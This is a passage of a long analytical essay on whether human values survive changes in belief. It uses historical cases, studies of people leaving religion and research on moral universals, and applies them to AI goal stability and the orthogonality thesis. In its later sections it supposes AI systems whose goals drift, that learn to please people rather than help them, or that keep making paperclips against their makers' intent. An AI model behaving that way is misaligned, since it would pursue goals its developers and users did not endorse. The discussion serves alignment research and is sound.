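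Treating silence in the sources as proof that nobody held a value could bias the count in either direction. If a coder does this with early sources, the list will miss values that people held then but later abandoned, and survival will look too common. Doing it with later sources will count some surviving values as abandoned, so survival will look too rare.

Beheim and colleagues mention a better rule from earlier research, in which researchers counted a society as lacking moralizing gods only when a detailed account of its religion didn't mention them. Coders could apply this rule to the fear that a suicide's body polluted the ground. A lack of any mention in legal records after the last highway burial wouldn't show that the fear had died out by then, because law reports seldom describe what villagers thought about their churchyards. The Scottish writer who did describe this found the fear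 still alive in 1852.

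## What would a fair base rate be?

Even if researchers filled every gap in the sources and agreed about every value on their list, the survival rate would still depend on which group of values they counted. In the invented society with 100 values, 40 per cent of all values kept their guidance, but only 20 per cent of the exposed ones did.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), explains that it arises when we can classify something in several ways and its probability depends on which we choose. The Victorian logician John Venn gave a fanciful example in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Both statistics could be true, and a doctor with a consumptive English patient would have to decide which to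 use.

The problem is obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, since they have to say which group they are measuring the frequency in. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations have their own versions of the problem, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief. So a personal estimate of the chance that a value will survive doesn't avoid the problem, because it still depends on what kind of value the person takes it to be.

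A late medieval family's duty to pay for masses for its dead could belong to any of these classes:

| Reference class | Question the survival rate answers |
|---|---|
| All values | How much of what people cared about continued? |
| Exposed values | How often did a value continue after people revised the belief behind it? |
| Exposed values whose object turned out not to exist | How often did people keep acting on a value when nothing was left for it to refer to? |
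| Values held by single persons | How often does someone who changes their mind go on living by the value? |
| Values held by cultures | How often do later generations live by it? |

The rate for all values is a reasonable measure of how much people's lives changed, but we can test the argument from history only on the exposed values.

Narrowing the class further helps with some questions, such as what happens to a value when people stop believing in its object. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but narrow classes soon have too few cases. A society's records might contain hundreds of exposed values but only a few dozen whose object people stopped believing in, and a class limited to the duty to pay for masses would have only one member.

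Counting by person and counting by culture can give opposite results. Suppose every villager who stops believing in God keeps giving alms out of habit, but none of their children start. Everyone who went through the change kept the value, so the survival rate by person is 100 per cent. Two generations later, nobody in the village gives alms, and the culture has lost the value. Conversely, a church can maintain a fast for centuries by recruiting new members, even if everyone who leaves it stops fasting.

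### Laudan's list of dead theories

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about theories since the 1980s. Scientific realists believe our most successful theories are at least approximately true. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, predicts the electron's magnetic moment to better than one part in a billion, and realists think this would be a miracle if the theory were badly wrong. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument.

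In 1981 the American philosopher Larry Laudan replied with a list of a dozen once-successful theories that scientists had since rejected, including phlogiston, caloric and the ether. He wrote that for every successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, there were half a dozen that don't. At that ratio, only one successful theory in seven was right, and we should expect most of today's to fail as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, supporters of this argument, called the pessimistic induction, expect present theories to be taught one day as history of science.

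Laudan introduced his ratio with "I daresay", and he hadn't counted anything to get it. Peter Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that the conclusion wouldn't follow even if the history were right. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain the mistake, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy, with an imaginary disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If 1,000 people take it, about 51 test positive and only one of them is ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of having the disease. Many people, including doctors, guess about 95 per cent because they forget how rare the disease is.

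Success indicates truth in the way a positive test indicates a disease. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 past theories were true, and that all 20 succeeded, along with 120 of the 980 false ones. Six sevenths of the successful theories were then false, as Laudan supposed, even though only about 12 per cent of false theories succeeded. Now suppose that half of today's 1,000 theories are true and that success is as reliable as before. The 500 true ones succeed, along with about 61 false ones, so 89 per cent of today's successful theories are true. Laudan's ratio could therefore be badly wrong for today's theories even if it is correct for past ones.

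Magnus and Callender think realists make the same mistake, since the no-miracles argument also depends on how common true theories are. Realists can't estimate this from the theories that mature sciences now accept, because scientists accepted those theories partly for their success. Lewis thought only a thorough survey of past theories, true and false, successful and unsuccessful, would settle the matter, and the difficulty of such a survey might explain why nobody had tried one. Magnus and Callender doubt there is even a neutral way to count theories. They ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, given that it changed over time and physicists held different versions of it.

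Some philosophers have resisted the charge of fallacy. Saatsi (2005), in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, defended Laudan by arguing that he was attacking the realists' step from success to truth, and that realists still have to show which of his premises is false. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, defended the realists by arguing that the charge assumes someone has drawn theories at random from a population. A blog post, *The no miracles argument may not commit* (2016), argues more simply that people commit the fallacy when they ignore a base rate they have, and that nobody has one for true theories. By the same reasoning, someone who guesses that most exposed values survived isn't committing the base-rate fallacy, but has very little evidence for the guess.

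### Drawing theories at random

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to replace Laudan's examples with a random sample. For a 2013 article, Mizrahi searched four reference works for the word "theory", found 124 instances and picked 40 with a random number generator. Scientists had abandoned 15 per cent of these theories, or 27 per cent counting those they still debated. *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* reports a second sample of 40 items, drawn from 1,046 search results for "theory", "entity" and "posit". Scientists still accepted 32 of them, including electrons, enzymes and covalent bonds. They debated another five, such as superstrings, and had abandoned three: the ether, absolute space and epigenesis.

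These figures are far from Laudan's six in seven, but the samples also have a survivorship problem. *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a blog post about the first sample, points out that three of the four reference works describe present-day science and are much less likely to mention discarded theories. The fourth is a history of science, and the post raises the question of whether the percentages would change if Mizrahi had used only that one. Mizrahi answers that the science dictionaries do have entries for some discarded theories. Still, the editor of a physics dictionary has no reason to include all of them.

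Age affects both sides' samples. Ludwig Fahrbach, whom Mizrahi cites, found that scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century earlier, when they had done only about 5 per cent of all scientific work to date. That makes the list a poor guide to modern science. But recent theories, as *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* notes, have had less time to run into contrary evidence, so a sample full of them may overstate how many theories survive. The philosopher K. Brad Wray called Mizrahi's early results preliminary and thought 40 theories too few to settle anything.

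### Which lessons apply to values?

Mizrahi's samples show that drawing items at random doesn't help if the list already leaves out the ones that didn't survive. Schwartz's ten basic values would be a poor list to draw from for the same reason.

Magnus and Callender also point out that even a perfect sample of the past might not be enough. They compare the problem to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and then drawing only from the second. The draws are a good guide to the first urn only if both urns have the same mix of colours. Similarly, a complete count of the values people lost when they stopped believing in purgatory might be a bad guide to the effects of a discovery about personal identity, which would put different values at risk.

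They advised judging each case on its evidence instead of arguing about science as a whole. Physicists came to believe in atoms because of experiments on atoms, without needing to know how often such theories turn out to be true. Ruhmkorff (2014), in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, reaches a milder conclusion, that pessimism about science is promising only in limited fields, such as medical research, where people have examined how reliable the findings are. For values, this would mean separate rates for burial duties, food rules and so on, each based on fewer but more similar cases.

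The comparison with scientific theories fails because values have no agreed test of success. Scientists can test a theory's predictions, so philosophers can ask how often a theory that passes the tests is false. Survival can't serve as the test for values. Gentlemen fought duels for centuries, but that doesn't show they were right to, and if we called a value successful because it lasted, every surviving value would be successful by definition. The base-rate fallacy in its medical form therefore has no exact counterpart here, because we only want to know how common survival was, not to diagnose anything else from it.

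In one way this makes values easier to count than false theories. Philosophers have to trust present science to say that a past theory was false, but a historian can establish that a family stopped paying for masses without deciding whether purgatory exists. Replacement is harder to show, because people often keep the names of their old values. Scientists mostly drop the name of a thing they have stopped believing in, so Mizrahi could use word counts to show that biologists write about oxygen and no longer about phlogiston.

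### An invented example with 12 values

Suppose a researcher lists 12 exposed values from old catechisms and conduct books before finding out what became of them. (These numbers are also invented.) The coders decide that people reinterpreted 4 of the values, replaced 5 and abandoned 3.

The researcher starts by treating every survival rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If *k* of *n* values survive, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution. Its mean is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as if the researcher had seen one extra survivor and one extra loss.

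| Rule | Survivors | Distribution | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 of 12 | Beta(5, 9) | 5/14, or 36% | 14% to 61% |
| Lenient | 9 of 12 | Beta(10, 4) | 10/14, or 71% | 46% to 91% |

Switching from the strict to the lenient rule moves the estimate by 36 points. With only 12 values, each estimate is also uncertain by 20 to 26 points in either direction, so the choice of rule matters about as much as the small sample. A reader who knew the facts but not the rule could believe anything from 14 to 91 per cent.

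A bigger sample would reduce only one of these problems. With 120 values in the same proportions, the strict interval would shrink to 26–42 per cent and the lenient one to 67–82 per cent. The intervals would no longer overlap, and nearly all the remaining disagreement would be about whether a replaced value had survived. Individual coding decisions also matter. If the coders reclassified two of the five replaced values in the list of 12 as reinterpreted, the strict estimate would rise from 36 to 50 per cent.

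The calculation also treats the 12 values as independent. If they came in four groups of three, with outcomes correlated within each group (*ρ* = 0.5), they would contain about as much information as six independent values, and the strict interval would widen to 10–71 per cent. No interval allows for a biased list, so the researcher has to address any bias before calculating one.

### People who leave a religion

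Psychologists can follow people who leave a religion now. Unlike historians, they can observe which values don't survive, because people who have given up a value can still answer a questionnaire about it. Wei Dai guessed that people who lose their faith mostly fall back on what they were already doing, and these studies give some evidence on whether they do.

The psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues proposed in *Religious residue* that people who leave religion keep some of the habits and attitudes of believers. Young (2020) describes their three studies in *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past*. In the first study, just over 3,000 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong answered questions about their beliefs and how helpful they were to others. About 21 per cent were formerly religious. On several measures, religious people scored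 highest, followed by people who had left religion and then people who had never been religious.

The second study, of 1,626 people in the same places, measured some behaviour. Participants could give part of their payment to Save the Children and volunteer for an extra survey. Religious people donated the most, followed by those who had left religion and then those who had never belonged to one. Among those who volunteered for the survey, religious people offered more time than either of the other groups. Young worried that asking about religion first might have reminded current and former believers to be generous. Van Tongeren thought this unlikely because participants had answered so many other questions.

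The third study used annual surveys of New Zealand voters from 2009 to 2017. In a given year, people were much more likely to leave their religion and keep volunteering than to leave and stop. But most volunteers probably continue from one year to the next whatever they believe. A better test would compare volunteers who left their religion with volunteers who kept it.

Later work looked at particular values. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) measured the five concerns of moral foundations theory in samples of 312 and 957 people, and then in 2,071 adolescents and young adults surveyed four times. *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) also used repeated surveys, but measured the values on Schwartz's list. Two of the researchers report in *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done* (The Conversation)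 that they followed the same young people for 10 or 11 years, until their mid-to-late twenties.

| Value or attitude | People who had left a religion, compared with the other groups |
|---|---|
| Fairness | About as high as religious people |
| Care, loyalty, authority, purity | Between religious and never-religious people |
| Security, conformity, tradition | Between religious and never-religious people |
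| Benevolence | Lower than religious people, and not clearly different from the never-religious |
| Self-direction, pleasure, achievement | Higher than never-religious people |

A position in the middle can mean very different things. Let *R*, *L* and *N* be the average scores of religious people, leavers and the never-religious. If the never-religious show where leavers would end up with no residue at all, the share they have kept is:

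share kept = (*L* − *N*) / (*R* − *N*)

If *R* is 5 and *N* is 4, leavers who score 4.8 and leavers who score 4.2 are both in the middle, but the first group has kept 80 per cent of the difference and the second only 20 per cent. According to The Conversation, the values of people who leave are more like those of religious Americans than those of other non-religious Americans, which would require leavers to have kept more than 50 per cent of the difference. Schwadel and colleagues make a weaker claim in their summary, that leavers were closer to religious people on these traditional values than the never-religious were. That would be true if leavers had kept any of the difference.

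The residue also seems to fade. The Conversation reports that the longer people had been out of a religion, the more their values resembled those of people who had never had one. The residue was strongest in former evangelical Protestants, and smaller and less consistent in former Catholics and mainline Protestants. Some of it may depend on continued contact. *No longer religious but still spending money religiously*, a set of three studies with 2,214 participants, found that people who had left religion were willing to pay more for religious products than the never-religious were. Rituals and time spent with religious people partly explained the difference. For example, a former Catholic may buy a crucifix for a niece's confirmation mainly because of family ties.

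Politics changed more completely. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combined eight samples totaling 11,017 people from three countries. Adults who had left religion were more liberal than religious people and, when the researchers pooled the samples, more liberal than people who had never been religious. Among 1,857 adolescents and young adults, leaving predicted becoming more liberal over time. In another group of young people, those who had left were as liberal as those who had never been religious, and PsyPost's *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion* reports that how long ago they had left made no difference.

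Some studies find no residue. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a conference poster, surveyed 1,304 American adults about cooperation, including duties to family and deference to superiors. It found no significant differences between people who were religious, had left religion or had never been religious. *Religious Pro-Sociality* had 766 Spaniards play games in which they divided money with others or decided whether to trust them. Two groups of non-religious people behaved alike, which the researchers took as evidence against lasting effects of early education.

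Jokela and Laakasuo (2023), in *Health trajectories of individuals who quit active religious attendance*, followed 6,592 Americans who had attended services at least monthly and then stopped. Their smoking, heavy drinking, cannabis use and lack of exercise did not get worse over ten years. Quitting church was apparently not followed by the collapse in temperance that some people feared, at least in this group. But people can stop attending services without changing their beliefs, and many sober people never had a religious reason for being sober.

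### Who leaves, and what they had to lose

People choose whether to leave a religion, and those who leave often already differed from those who stay. BYU's *The Tides of Religion* (2025) lists personality, politics, education and family among the factors linked to leaving. Someone who already disliked obeying authority may leave a strict church for that reason. If researchers survey this person only afterwards, they could mistake the dislike for a result of leaving and conclude that the person stopped valuing obedience, when the person never valued it.

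The same difficulty arises with people who join a religion. Schwadel and colleagues found that young Americans who took up a religion cared more about security than people who had always had one. In Gayman (2021), *'Residue effect'*, Schwadel says the team couldn't tell from the study whether these converts had learned to value security from their new church or had joined because they already did. Repeated surveys help because they record what people thought before they changed, but a teenager may have begun to doubt years before telling a researcher.

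Weak commitment could make survival look too common. In *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion*, only 20 per cent of the people who had left religion said they had once been deeply committed. Many of the others may never have based their values on their faith. If their honesty or kindness never depended on God, it counts as untouched by their leaving. Care for others may often be independent of faith in this way. *Religious Moral Righteousness Over Care* (Saroglou and Craninx, 2021), a review that combined 45 studies, found that religion was associated more with concern for purity and order than with care for others. A better test is therefore what happens to purity, authority and tradition, which leavers kept only in part.

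Leaving a religion is also not the same as having an ontological crisis. A person can stop calling themselves a Methodist and still believe in God, or keep attending church for years after losing all belief. To measure the effect of a changed ontology, researchers would have to ask people at each survey what they believed, as well as which religion they belonged to.

### The range the evidence allows

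Nobody seems to have made a full count of exposed values for even one society. People abandoned the Hawaiian rule against eating together, the fear of a suicide's corpse and the duty to bury the dead for a physical resurrection once they no longer held the beliefs behind them. Promise-keeping probably survived the loss of its religious justification largely intact. So the strict rate for exposed values is above 0 and below 100 per cent, but these examples can't give a more precise figure. Historians wrote about them because they were striking, so, like Laudan's theories, they aren't a random sample.

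The evidence is a little better for individuals. Over about ten years, people who leave a religion seem to keep some of their attachment to broad values such as tradition and authority, and they probably lose more of it later. A survival rate near zero is therefore unlikely for individuals in the short run. This is weak evidence about cultures, where most of the change may happen between parents and children.

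Estimating the strict rate to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 100 independent values. If the values came in groups of eight with fairly similar outcomes, it would take more than 400.

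## Does selection weaken what is inferred about AI goals?

The claim that human values survived can support two different conclusions about AI. The first is that a machine might keep even an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, as it became far more intelligent. The commenter who mentioned the physics students argued this in defense of the orthogonality thesis. The second is that if values usually last, good ones should too, which could reassure people who train AI systems to be honest and kind.

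### Odd goals and good goals

A lower survival rate weakens both inferences, though not equally. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. The weak form holds only that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. This would still stand even if 95 per cent of exposed human values had failed, because it requires only that such a mind be possible. The strong form holds that an agent with an odd goal is no harder to make, apart from the difficulty of working out how to achieve the goal. Human history supports this poorly if people usually found it hard to keep a goal after losing the beliefs behind it.

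The inference about good values is more demanding, because several values have to survive together. An AI that stayed honest but stopped caring whether it hurt people would not be reassuring. Suppose decent conduct depends on ten values, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving a change of ontology. The chance that all ten survive is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about one in a thousand. Values probably survive or fail in groups, which would raise both figures. The strict rate is the relevant one here, because the lenient rate would count honesty as surviving in an AI that still called itself honest but had changed its mind about what counts as a lie.

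Selection also reduces how much anyone can learn from a single example. Suppose someone thinks the survival rate for exposed values is equally likely to be 80 or 20 per cent. If they heard about examples at random, one survivor would make the higher rate four times as likely as the lower one. But if survivors are nine times as easy to notice as losses, the next example would be a survivor 97 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 69 per cent of the time at the lower one, so a survivor would make the higher rate only 1.4 times as likely as the lower. An example of a value that was never exposed, such as the students' taste in art, is no evidence about the rate.

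### Do goals shift as understanding grows?

A low survival rate gives some support to the view that an agent's goals change as it learns more. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls one version of this view the obliqueness thesis. It holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals, contrary to the strong form of orthogonality, but does not lead all agents to the same final goals.

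One of Taylor's arguments starts from de Blanc's problem. A more intelligent agent tends to have a more realistic ontology, so goals that depend on the ontology are likely to vary with intelligence. Paperclips are a natural thing for a mind at about the human level to care about, but they might be an awkward category for a much more intelligent one. Taylor has seen no satisfactory way to translate old goals into new ontologies and would reconsider if someone found one. Wei Dai replied that the lack of a known method is very weak evidence that none exists.

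Taylor also doubts that minds have a separate component for values, which could stay fixed while their beliefs improved. An agent that thinks floods are twice as likely as its neighbour does, relative to everything else, but cares half as much about what happens in a flood, will make the same choices as the neighbour. Conduct alone can't show which part of the difference is belief and which is value. (This limits the conduct test too, so historians need some independent evidence of what people believed.)

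Taylor's model of how goals might change is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. Some statements can't be settled from the given axioms, so no proof forces their probabilities to 0 or 1, but the method keeps revising those probabilities to make them consistent with its other results. Goals may behave similarly if further thought limits what an agent can sensibly want without fully determining it. Taylor guessed that values are only about three degrees from full convergence, but admitted that it was unclear what this number measured.

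The 2026 essay on selection pressure agrees that goals change and, following the philosopher Nick Land, expects the most successful systems to end up valuing intelligence itself. Some of its evidence comes from human history. An urge to explore the next valley became a project to map the radiation left over from the early universe, and a desire for status somehow led to abstract mathematics and expeditions to Antarctica. But these examples are selected too, and the essay concedes that people remain "embarrassingly mammalian". Someone who knew humans only through the Large Hadron Collider might conclude that they no longer cared about food and sex, but supermarkets and nightclubs show that they still do.

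*Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), a blog post, gives the example of an agent given the goal to "cure cancer" in 1950. According to the post, people then treated cancer as one disease. Researchers have since found hundreds of ways cells can go wrong, so the agent would have had to decide what a cure now meant. The post concludes that learning alone can't keep a goal's meaning fixed, and that an agent with stable goals must rely on something else, such as a privileged ontology.

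Curing cancer is an example of a goal that needed reinterpreting but didn't collapse. A doctor from 1950 would be surprised to learn that different tumours need different drugs, but would still recognise a patient who had recovered. The argument that a goal doesn't determine its own future meaning may well be correct, but how often the new meaning changes conduct depends on the goal.

### A shift is not an improvement

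A survival rate measures how many values changed, not whether they improved. Taylor and the 2026 essay both deny that greater intelligence makes an agent friendly to humans. *The Collapse of Fixed Goals* (2025), a companion to the post about curing cancer, is more optimistic, arguing that an AI able to reflect on its goals couldn't stably hold harmful ones because they "dissolve under reinterpretation". On this view, an AI that understood why people had asked for paperclips would also understand when to stop making them.

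It is possible to understand the purpose behind a goal without sharing that purpose. Most people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and many of them use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood anything. An AI could similarly know that its makers wanted only a few boxes of paperclips and carry on making more. Harmful human values also don't reliably disappear as people learn more about the world. Some people who know that the Earth goes round the Sun still kill their daughters for the family's honour.

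A study of books also doesn't show a steady widening of moral concern. According to the abstract quoted in New Savanna's *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism* (2025), Michael Jetter measured morally universal language in 15 million books in five languages and found that it became markedly rarer in all five between 1800 and 2000. Many countries abolished slavery and gave women the vote in those two centuries, so the language in books may be a bad guide to how people behaved. Still, the finding doesn't support the assumption that more knowledge brings wider moral concern.

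People may still feel that values have mostly changed for the better. They would feel this even if the changes were random, because people judge the past by the values they ended up with. Suppose a society answers ten moral questions with yes or no, and each generation changes its answer to one question picked at random. Someone looking back would agree with their parents' generation on nine questions, with their grandparents' on 8.2 on average, and with their great-grandparents' on about 7.6. History would look to them like steady progress towards the truth.

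Some changes in human values may have been real improvements for reasons people can give, so none of this shows that moral progress is an illusion. But a low survival rate of human values is no reason to expect an AI with bad goals to acquire good ones. If human values often failed to survive, an AI's good values might be lost in the same way.

### Values found in every society

Defenders of the human record can point to values that appear almost everywhere. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) starts from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to predict that every society would approve of seven kinds of conduct: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

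They then searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies from around the world. Of 3,460 relevant paragraphs, 761 contained a moral judgement about at least one of the seven. These paragraphs contained 962 judgements, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where one anthropologist reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated by others.

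*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each value. The table shows the share of societies in which each method found each value.

| Value | 60 societies, read by people | Same 60, read by computer | All 256, read by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 90% |
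| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (the computer also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The computer's figures are mostly too high. In the original sample, the computer picked out 579 paragraphs about family values, but the human coders had found such values in only 110 of them. It also can't distinguish praise from blame, so a sentence that calls helping your family good gets the same score as one that calls it bad. Alfano and colleagues found some apparent exceptions when they read the paragraphs themselves. For example, one anthropologist wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead.

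The human coders were also generous, counting the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The descriptions are very broad too, which is the problem of grain again. A slave-owner and an abolitionist may both respect property, and Curry and colleagues note that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that in some of them people could own each other.

These samples avoid one kind of selection because the seven values came from a theory, not from a list of what modern people admire. But the theory has no separate place for purity. The psychologist Paul Bloom, whose comments appeared with the original study, objected that people everywhere also care about sex and the treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cited the Indian ban on killing cows as a moral rule unrelated to cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning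 and Judgment*, a review of the field, says that the theory neglects disgust. Curry and colleagues replied that many such rules may turn out to serve cooperation. Until someone shows that they do, the study leaves out much of what people have tied to souls and sacred order, where values are most likely to have been lost.

The earliest anthropological source dates from 1704 and about half are from 1967 or later, so a value that a society gave up before anyone arrived to describe it could not be counted. The sample of 60 societies also included only those with at least 1,200 pages of reliable description. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of beliefs about divine punishment, warns that databases of this kind suffer from missing data, unrepresentative samples and old-fashioned coding schemes.

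Older texts can partly fill this gap. Daniel Sznycer and Carlton Patrick asked people in the United States and India to rate the seriousness of offences from one of three legal codes, without showing them the punishments. One code came from Eshnunna in Mesopotamia nearly 3,800 years ago, another from Tang China, and the third from modern Pennsylvania (UCF's *New study offers clues to origin of laws*). Offences that people rated as more serious tended to carry heavier punishments in the code. This is good evidence that people's sense of which crimes are worse has lasted a long time. The study doesn't identify acts that the lawmakers punished but nobody would now call crimes.

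*Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025) describes a way to look for those. The researchers had AI models work out moral categories from lists of acts thought to bring divine punishment, including lists from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel, because they doubted that modern theories covered everything people in such societies cared about. A list like this is a better starting point for calculating a survival rate than seven values chosen in advance, though it would contain too many offences against gods to represent a whole way of life.

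Even perfect evidence of universal values wouldn't show that exposed values survive. The 60 societies had very different beliefs about gods, ancestors and the cosmos. If they all approved of returning favours, that value probably didn't depend on any of those beliefs, so it counts as untouched. To use the human record as evidence that exposed values survive, defenders would need to show that people based these values on beliefs they later gave up, and then kept the values. To apply the result to an AI, they would also need to show that it faces similar problems of cooperation. People may value reciprocity because they need one another's help, and an AI that needed nobody's help might have no reason to value it.

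### What if feelings decide which values survive?

The values that survived may have something in common, and if so, we could learn from it which kinds of values last. Similarly, an engineer who learns that bombers survive hits to the fuselage but not to the engines knows more than the overall loss rate. If values backed by strong feelings usually last and others usually don't, we could predict which of an agent's values are likely to survive.

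The philosopher Shaun Nichols tested something like this with rules of etiquette. *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002) reports that sixteenth-century rules against disgusting acts were much more likely to survive than other rules of the period. This evidence is unusually good because it starts from an old list that included rules that later died out. *Norms with feeling* (Nichols, 2002) reports an experiment in which people treated a disgusting breach of manners, such as spitting at the table, more like a moral wrong than a breach of convention.

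But feelings can change too. Norbert Elias showed that polite Europeans only gradually came to find spitting disgusting, so the feeling had to develop before it could protect the modern rule against spitting. Strong feelings, such as horror at a suicide's corpse, also failed to preserve some of the values they supported. And a feeling can outlast the conduct it supported. English gentlemen still feared shame after 1850, but by then fighting a duel was more likely to bring shame than to prevent it.

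In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Kaj Sotala (2016) suggests that the brain groups together situations that have led to rewards, and that the resulting concepts take on a good or bad feeling of their own. This feeling might keep a value going, because some concepts retain it even after the original reward stops. Others lose their appeal because people valued them only as a means. On this account, someone who grew up enjoying family meals on the Sabbath might still love them after losing their faith, but stop attending a service they had only sat through for God's sake.

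An AI would likewise have to keep responding to situations as good or bad after it changed its account of what those situations consisted of. Training might produce something like this, since developers reward some outputs and not others. But the response would be attached to whatever the training actually rewarded, which could be pleasing people instead of helping them. Sotala's paper is about how a machine could learn what humans value, but a machine could learn this without coming to value the same things.

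If values survive because of feelings, the human record is weak evidence that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal, which is usually imagined as a bare instruction with no feelings behind it. The record suggests that good values would last only in an AI whose equivalent of feelings is attached to the right things. Even in humans, feelings don't preserve only what is good. Clark and Fessler (2015) defend disgust as morally beneficial in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research*, but they were answering many critics who consider it harmful.

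### Correction or failure?

Some apparent losses of values may be corrections of factual beliefs. A widow who pays for masses because she believes her husband is suffering in purgatory loses her reason to continue once she decides purgatory doesn't exist. She may want to relieve his suffering as much as ever, but she no longer thinks he is suffering, so it would be odd to treat her stopping as evidence that her values didn't last.

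This defence is partly right, but it can easily be stretched to cover values that people really did abandon. Any abandoned value can be restated as a conditional one, such as "help souls in purgatory, if there are any", and would then survive every discovery by definition. A better test is whether the person would return to the old conduct if they regained the old belief. If someone who stopped paying for masses would start again on regaining their belief in purgatory, they kept the value and changed only a belief. Otherwise, they lost the value.

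A correction also needs a purpose that people can still identify. Sotala gives an example from American law, which once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. Under that rule, every long aeroplane flight would have been a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Landowners lost a legal right but very little of what they had wanted it for. A machine that had learned the old rule but not the reasons for it couldn't have told whether the new one was a sensible revision or a theft.

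*The Collapse of Fixed Goals* similarly describes reinterpretation as a search for truth. An AI that decided "paperclips" meant anything it found interesting would be deceiving itself, which would make it worse at predicting the world. That may rule out some silly reinterpretations, but several others are often consistent with the truth. For example, two people can agree that there is no God, and one may devote himself to the poor while the other no longer sees a reason to help them.

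This defence works in a given case only if people changed their conduct because they learned that a belief was false, and the new conduct served what they had wanted all along. Many historical changes fail the first condition. Parliament, for example, allowed interest on loans because merchants needed credit, and no one had discovered anything new about the nature of money. For an AI, the defence also requires a deeper purpose that its makers would endorse. Tegmark's AI could be right about souls and still have no reason to look after people once it stopped trying to get them into heaven.

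Correction may also threaten good values more than odd ones. Physics is unlikely to show that paperclips don't exist. They are more like heat or apples, which turned out to consist of something unexpected, than like souls. Concepts such as a person, consent or a free choice may be less secure. Wei Dai worried about what would happen to values that refer to separate people if minds could copy themselves or merge. The historical losses are therefore a warning about values that depend on a contested picture of human beings, but only a weak reason to expect an AI to stop valuing paperclips.

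### Single minds and generations

Much of the change in human values happened as one generation replaced another. The jurors who excused suicides in 1780, for example, were different men from those who condemned them in 1680. So a culture's values can have a low survival rate even if nearly everyone keeps their own values for life. Sotala reports Jonathan Haidt's suggestion that people immersed in a culture between the ages of 9 and 15 may permanently absorb its norms. If so, an adult who accepts a new theory of the cosmos might keep living by the old values while their children absorb different ones.

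Losses between generations add up, even when each is too small to alarm a parent. About 18 generations have passed since Copernicus published his theory in 1543, if a generation lasts 27 years. If each generation passed on a random 91 per cent of the exposed values it had received, or about ten in eleven, only about 18 per cent would remain today.

People who leave a religion seem to keep some of their old attitudes for at least several years, which fits this picture fairly well. But adults can also change quickly. The Hawaiians who sat down to eat together in 1819 had grown up under the rule against it, and many gave up the rule within weeks.

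People may come through scientific revolutions because their values are loosely organised. Human Iterations' *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* argues that humans cope so well because they have no single fixed utility function. A person's perspective differs slightly between morning coffee and an evening walk, and they also carry around imagined versions of other people's views. When a discovery upsets one of these perspectives, others can take over, so the person gets through the ontological crisis, but with somewhat altered values. The essay accepts that a machine capable of original science would probably have to be open to changes in its values too, and might end up with goals that are alien to us.

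This defence would succeed if people who changed their minds usually kept the values that depended on the old belief, and if an AI were more like one of those people than like a culture. Neither is certain. An AI that kept learning for years might be like a very long-lived person. But developers also replace old models with new ones and use the output of one model to train the next, which is closer to how parents and teachers pass on a culture. The loss of values between human generations would then be relevant again, even if no individual model changed its goals.

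A single AI might also go through several changes of ontology much faster than any human has. Copernican astronomy, Darwinian evolution and quantum mechanics emerged over nearly four centuries, so no one had to adjust to all three in one lifetime. If values are lost mainly when parents fail to pass them on, an AI that learns quickly could avoid most of the losses in the human record, but if they are lost mainly when beliefs change, it could suffer centuries' worth of losses in its own lifetime.
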